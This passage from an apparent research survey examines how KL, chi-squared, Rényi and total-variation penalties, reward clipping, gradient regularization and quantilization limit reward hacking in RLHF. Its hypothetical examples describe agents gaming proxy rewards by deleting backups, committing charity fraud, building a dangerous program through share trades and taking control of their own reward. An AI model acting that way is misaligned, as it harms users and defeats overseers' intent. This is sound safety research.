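- In chatbot training, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.
- In a simple grid world, a robot could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appeared to be watered.

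The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for each type of penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the rows use different units. "Visits" here means pairs of states and actions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
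| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching the penalty from actions to visits generally helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. When the penalty applied to actions, the two divergences gave almost the same results, and the chatbot's gain of 0.13 from chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Chi-squared had a clear advantage only in the tomato environment. In the pandemic simulation, the best result (−10.2) came from a KL penalty on visited states alone.

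Choosing the best strength for each penalty required the true reward, which developers don't normally have. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared penalties on visits worked well over a wider range of strengths, which may be the more useful advantage in practice.

### Learning directly from preferences

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on annotators' comparisons. DPO treats β · ln(P/R) as the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to a reply, up to a constant for each prompt. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) change one line of DPO by adding the ratio P/R to its logarithm. An implicit reward of 10β then corresponds to a ratio of about 8, compared with about 22,000 in standard DPO.

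Huang and colleagues prove that this adds a chi-squared penalty and protects against overoptimization when comparisons are scarce. The number of comparisons needed depends on how well they cover the one policy the developers hope to match, whereas ordinary guarantees may require good coverage of every policy training could produce. But the result concerns errors from too little data. If annotators consistently prefer flattering answers, more comparisons will teach the policy to flatter more reliably.

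### Training with extreme rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on a language model with artificially stretched rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on conversations, then trained it by GRPO against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. They stretched the rewards by raising them to the 8th power, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.004 and a score of 3 into 6,561, so a few replies dominate the training signal. They trained for up to 1,500 steps at each Rényi order from 1 (KL) to 10 and tested the policy on 128 new prompts every 10 steps.

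A separate evaluator's score collapsed under KL but typically leveled off at orders 2 to 10. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of stretching them gave the same pattern.

The evaluator is a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters and may share some of the proxy's errors, so a steady score doesn't prove that the replies stayed good. Zhang and colleagues also kept β at 1 for every order. Since a higher order gives the same policy an equal or larger divergence, some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. A KL run with a larger β would have helped to separate the effect of the order from that of a stronger penalty. Their theorem doesn't explain the result, because it assumes a fixed budget and the experiment used a penalty.

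Rényi penalties also helped in the experiment where the heavy tail came from a reward model's flaws. At orders 2 and 4, that model's scores and a second reward model's ratings tended to rise together and then level off, and extreme scores were less common, especially at order 4. Neither reward model was given the prompts, so the ratings didn't measure whether the replies answered the prompts.

### Why total variation does worse

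Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves, regardless of how rarely humans take the actions involved. Moving 5 percentage points to an action that humans take half the time counts as much toward the limit as moving them to one that no human ever takes. A policy therefore gets the most reward by moving probability from the lowest-scoring actions to the highest-scoring one. This is why Cohen and colleagues found that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit.

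With a limit of 0.05, the AI with the full disk would ask the administrator 55% of the time instead of 60%, and delete the backups 5.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. This would raise the average proxy reward by 0.25 and lower average true utility by 4.75, even with a perfect model of human behavior.

KL divergence does better because its limit tightens, though slowly, as the event becomes rarer. Total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so a KL budget of 0.005 nats also keeps total variation within 0.05. Under that budget, a one-in-a-trillion event can happen at most 0.03% of the time, compared with 5% under the total variation limit alone.

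### Clipping the reward

Developers can also remove extreme rewards before training. If every reward lies within a range of width w, the average reward can rise by at most w times the total variation distance, which is at most w · √(KL/2). With a range of 10 points and a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, the gain is at most 0.35 points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The bound has to apply to each output's reward, because leveling off only the average leaves individual exploits as highly rewarded as before.

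Clipping also reduces milder errors. If the server AI's designers cap the proxy reward at 8, deleting the backups scores the same as clearing temporary files. The KL-optimal policy with β = 1 then deletes the backups 0.7% of the time instead of 4.7%, and average true utility rises from 2.1 to 6.1.

However, the designers must choose the cap without knowing which high scores are errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Suppose a strategy earns $1 million on 99 days and loses $500 million on the hundredth. On average, it loses about $4 million a day. If the designers clip each day's result to between −$1 million and $1 million, they introduce a reward error that makes the strategy appear to earn an average of $980,000 a day.

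Anchoring is safer when the size of a reward matters less than whether it is positive or negative. Researchers commonly clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues mention this as a case without such adverse effects. A bounded reward can still be high for bad outputs, as exploits of pass-or-fail tests show.

### Flatter optima and moving references

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that exploits often depend on small details. Two answers that differ only in a few brackets should be about equally good, so if the reward model scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. The researchers prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the less accurate the reward model is on that policy's outputs.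 Their proof treats actions as points in a continuous space, so it applies to text only by analogy.

Their remedy, gradient regularization, penalizes the steepness of the average reward as a function of the network's parameters. At each step, they compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again and use the difference to steer training toward flatter regions. In one setup, this raised update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

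In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics, with a language model of the same size judging its answers. The judge saw the correct answers but was easy to fool. Accuracy started at 37.5% and fell to 1.9% when training used no penalty. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. When exact rules checked the answers instead, the differences were much smaller, with accuracy reaching 72.9% with no penalty, 72.4% with KL and 75.7% with gradient regularization.

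Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor an optimum that is flat but wrong, though they saw no such case in their experiments. This might happen if an agent had taken control of its own reward, because its reward would stay high through many small changes in behavior.

They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a stronger reward model. A weaker KL penalty did not produce the same gain, so they attribute the gain to the resets leading training to flatter optima.

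In theory, though, resets remove the original anchor. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/β), so i rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by i. In the server example with β = 1, the optimal policy deletes the backups 4.7% of the time after one round, 44% after two and 88% after three.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines resets with a selective penalty for image generators. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also rewards diversity among good images. When the proxy measured whether a picture contained the requested text, training without a penalty raised the proxy score from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered a separate quality score from 9.70 to 8.11. GARDO reached a proxy score of 0.92 with a quality score of 9.75. The method depends on the other reward models not sharing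 the proxy's errors. It also doesn't penalize most images for differing from the reference model.

### Errors in the reference model remain

Suppose again that administrators delete the backups once in a billion times, but the reference model assigns this a probability of one in 1,000. If developers could measure divergence from the humans, an order-2 budget of 10 nats would limit the AI to deleting the backups at most 0.47% of the time. But a policy that always deletes them has a divergence from the model of only 6.9 nats at every order, so the same budget permits it when divergence is measured from the model.

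A higher-order penalty doesn't prevent the switch to reward maximization in Cohen and colleagues' theorem either, because the switch is possible even under a cap on probability ratios. Clipping the reward can make deletion less attractive, but it doesn't change the model's estimate. Every penalty in this family measures distance from the reference model, so correcting that model's errors requires a different reference, such as the pessimistic imitator.

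## How the two errors combine over long tasks

When the reference model overestimates how often people take an action and the reward overrates the same action, the two errors multiply. In terms of the probability that each distribution gives to an action,

anchored/trusted = (anchored/reference) × (reference/trusted).

A KL penalty or a cap on ratios limits only the first ratio on the right. The second ratio is the reference model's error, which carries over unchanged to the policy.

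### A fraudulent fundraising plan

Suppose a charity asks an agent to raise money, and one available plan is to invent a disaster and collect donations for its victims. People choose this plan with probability one in a billion, but the reference model puts the probability at one in a million. The proxy reward scores the fraud 12 and every honest plan 0, although the fraud's true utility is no higher than 0. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the fraud's odds by e^12, or about 163,000, so it chooses the fraud with probability

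0.163/(1 + 0.163) ≈ 14%.

Correcting either error would make the fraud rare:

| | Reward scores the fraud 0 | Reward scores the fraud 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the human probability | 1 in a billion | 0.016% |
| Model overestimates a thousandfold | 1 in a million | 14% |

With both errors, the agent commits fraud 14% of the time, about 140 million times as often as people do. Yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only 1.5 nats, and its divergence from humans is only 2.5 nats, because it behaves normally the other 86% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would commit fraud at most 5 times in a million, which is far below 14% but still up to 5,000 times the human rate.

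We can also express the model's error in points of reward. Let T(a) be the true human probability of an action, R(a) the reference model's and U(a) the proxy reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to

T(a) · exp((U(a) + β · ln(R(a)/T(a)))/β).

A perfect model of the humans, combined with an extra reward error of β · ln(R(a)/T(a)), would produce the same policy. At β = 1, the thousandfold overestimate has the same effect as 6.9 more points of reward. Doubling β lowers the chance of fraud to 0.04%, but no value of β can bring it below the model's estimate of one in a million.

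A little misplaced probability can also create the heavy tail that catastrophic Goodhart requires, because the theorem by Kwa and colleagues depends on the tail of the rewards under the reference model. Suppose everything people write has light-tailed rewards, but the reference model puts a millionth of its probability on text no person would write, whose rewards follow the power law t^−3. A policy can then add 15 points to its average reward with a KL divergence of 0.0038 nats. If all the reference model's text had this power-law tail, the same gain would take 0.0024 nats, so making the dangerous text a million times rarer barely reduces the risk.

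### Do the errors fall on the same actions?

How much harm the combination does depends on whether the errors coincide. Suppose there are many kinds of fraud, which people commit with a total probability of one in a billion. The model overestimates a thousandth of this fraud by a factor of 1,000, and the reward overrates a thousandth of it by 12 points. With β = 1 and no other errors, the agent's chance of committing fraud would be:

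| Overlap between the errors | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 million |
| What chance would produce | 1 in 3 million |
| Complete | 1 in 6,100 |

Fraud is about 500 times as likely when the two errors overlap completely as when they overlap by chance. But optimization favors actions with both errors even when the errors are independent. In the middle row, the kinds of fraud with both errors make up a millionth of human fraud but half of the agent's.

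There are two reasons to expect the errors to overlap more than they would by chance. Both models learn from ordinary behavior, so both have to extrapolate to unfamiliar plans. They also often start from the same pretrained language model. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers often build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single score. The reference model usually comes from a pretrained language model too. If the shared model treats some odd plan as a normal way to raise money, the reference model may overestimate the plan's probability and the reward model may score it too highly.

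Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit preferences in this way. They examined ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used prompts that asked for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word, and ranked possible answers by score. For the greatest thing, Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love," higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. The split persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical data, and it was surprisingly durable as they varied the source and amount of data.

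In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that language models acting as judges preferred more predictable text. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) measured how scoring errors relate to predictability by subtracting human scores from a model's scores and correlating the difference with the text's likelihood. For GPT-3.5, the overall rank correlation was 0.38 on writing sentences from structured data and 0.43 on correcting grammar, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5's likelihoods were unavailable, so the researchers used Llama's for both judges.

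Ohi and colleagues partly corrected the bias by putting eight highly biased examples in the prompt, along with their human scores. Llama's correlation on the first task fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both models are old, and current ones may be more or less biased.

A reward model's preference for likely text discourages rare plans, but overestimating a plan's probability weakens this effect. Suppose the reward model adds half a point for every nat of log probability. Overestimating the fraud's probability a thousandfold then adds 3.5 points to its score. The fraud still scores 5.8 points less than an equally good plan with a probability of one in ten, but with an accurate probability it would score 9.2 points less.

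The reward model might also give an unfamiliar plan a low score because it looks strange, or the reference model might underestimate the plan. Either mistake would offset the other model's error. But language models don't reliably give low scores when they should. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested them on judging whether documents were relevant to a search, and they rated documents above the human label far more often than below it. In yes-or-no judgments, every model was over 95% confident on average even when it was wrong, so a filter based on confidence would catch few of these errors. Since a KL-penalized policy depends only on the gaps between scores, inflation would do no harm if it raised every score equally, but it is dangerous if it raises the scores of bad options more than those of good ones.

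Some reward errors probably don't come from the pretrained network. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favored structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and examined the comparisons used to train reward models as a possible source of such biases. There is no particular reason to expect a reference model that was never trained on those comparisons to share the resulting errors.

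The two errors seem likely to be positively correlated, but the size of the correlation for dangerous plans is unknown. The studies cover single words, ordinary sentences and search results. They also relate scores to the probability a model gives a text, whereas the combined error depends on how far that probability exceeds the probability that a human would write the text. Building the two models from different pretrained networks would probably reduce the correlation, though networks trained on similar text may still share mistakes.

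### Anchoring each step or the whole plan

The fundraising example treats a plan as one choice, but an agent usually carries out a plan in steps. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and people take each one independently a tenth of the time. They complete the whole plan once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 can take every step with certainty, and so complete the plan every time. If the reference model also overestimates the probability of each step by a factor of two, the upper limit on how many times more likely the agent is than people to complete a ten-step plan is 20^10, or about 10 trillion.

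Quantilizing whole plans with q = 0.1 allows a factor of only 10 relative to the reference model. To get the same guarantee one step at a time, the agent would need q = 0.79 at each step, which means discarding only the worst 21% of its options. As an illustration, suppose a task consists of ten independent decisions, and the reference model's score on each is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| What the agent quantilizes | Average total score | Largest factor for a whole plan |
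|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation) | 5.0 | 1 |
| Each decision, q = 0.79 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Whole plans, q = 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Each decision, q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 billion |

Whole-plan quantilizing makes better use of a given limit, but it loses most of the improvement available from optimizing each decision, and the loss grows with the length of the task. With q = 0.1 for the whole plan, the agent beats imitation by about 32% over ten decisions but by only about 3% over a thousand. To keep the same improvement per decision, the designers would have to shrink q exponentially as the task gets longer, which would give up the guarantee.

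A limit on whole plans also depends on how accurately we model whole plans, and small overestimates of the probability of single steps compound over a plan. The human record also contains fewer complete plans than steps. If a fundraising campaign takes 10,000 decisions, a record of a million decisions covers only 100 campaigns. Even if none of them involved fraud, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the human rate of fraud is below about 3% per campaign.

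### Repeated decisions

An agent that finishes one plan will usually start another. With both errors, the fundraising agent has a 78% chance of committing fraud at least once in ten campaigns. Even with an accurate reference model, the reward error alone gives it a 15% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand campaigns.

Taylor's ordinary quantilizers have a weakness in repeated games, which MIRI lists among their limits, because choices that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and people do each half the time. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. The agent could write and launch a dangerous program by trading in the right order. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under human behavior, but the whole sequence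 is 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

This can't happen if the decisions are independent and their harms add up. Quantilizing each decision with q = 0.1 then raises the total expected harm by at most a factor of 10, however many decisions there are. A more general version of quantilization lets earlier actions affect later situations, but assumes that harm depends only on which situations the agent visits and adds up across them. It penalizes the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a situation and how often the reference policy does. If the designers can list every situation and know how actions lead from one to another, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. In the share-trading example, however, each situation would have to include the whole record so far, so the list would be impossibly long.

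Another suggestion is to train a second network to find a measure of possible harm that stays low on average over human plans but is as high as possible for the agent's plans. The agent learns to keep that measure low. If the network could represent every possible measure of harm, the result would be a quantilizer over whole plans. A real network would miss harms it can't learn to recognize.

Kolb's research proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, suggests approximating whole-plan quantilization with reinforcement learning. The agent would favor complete histories whose total reward passes a threshold. A sharp cutoff is hard to train on, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth one. This amounts to using a KL penalty and smoothly capping the total reward. Because the cap applies to the total, the agent has to keep track of the reward it has already earned. In the fundraising example, a cap of 3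 would reduce the fraud's advantage from 12 points to about 3, and its probability from 14% to about 2 in 100,000.

The method can fail when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a charity gala raises enough money to pass the threshold half the time. When it fails, only fraud can still reach the threshold, and the reference model commits fraud in one in a million of those cases. Only about a millionth of all successful histories include fraud. But every successful history that follows a failed gala includes it, so an agent that copies successful histories at each step will commit fraud whenever the gala fails, which happens in half of its campaigns.

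Kolb acknowledges that such an agent can seek or avoid risk inappropriately when its environment is random. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm corrects this for ordinary KL penalties, but quantilization would need further adjustments. Taylor's original formulation avoids the problem because it ranks complete policies by expected reward, before anyone knows how the gala will turn out. Kolb considers that approach infeasible for an agent that has to choose actions one at a time.
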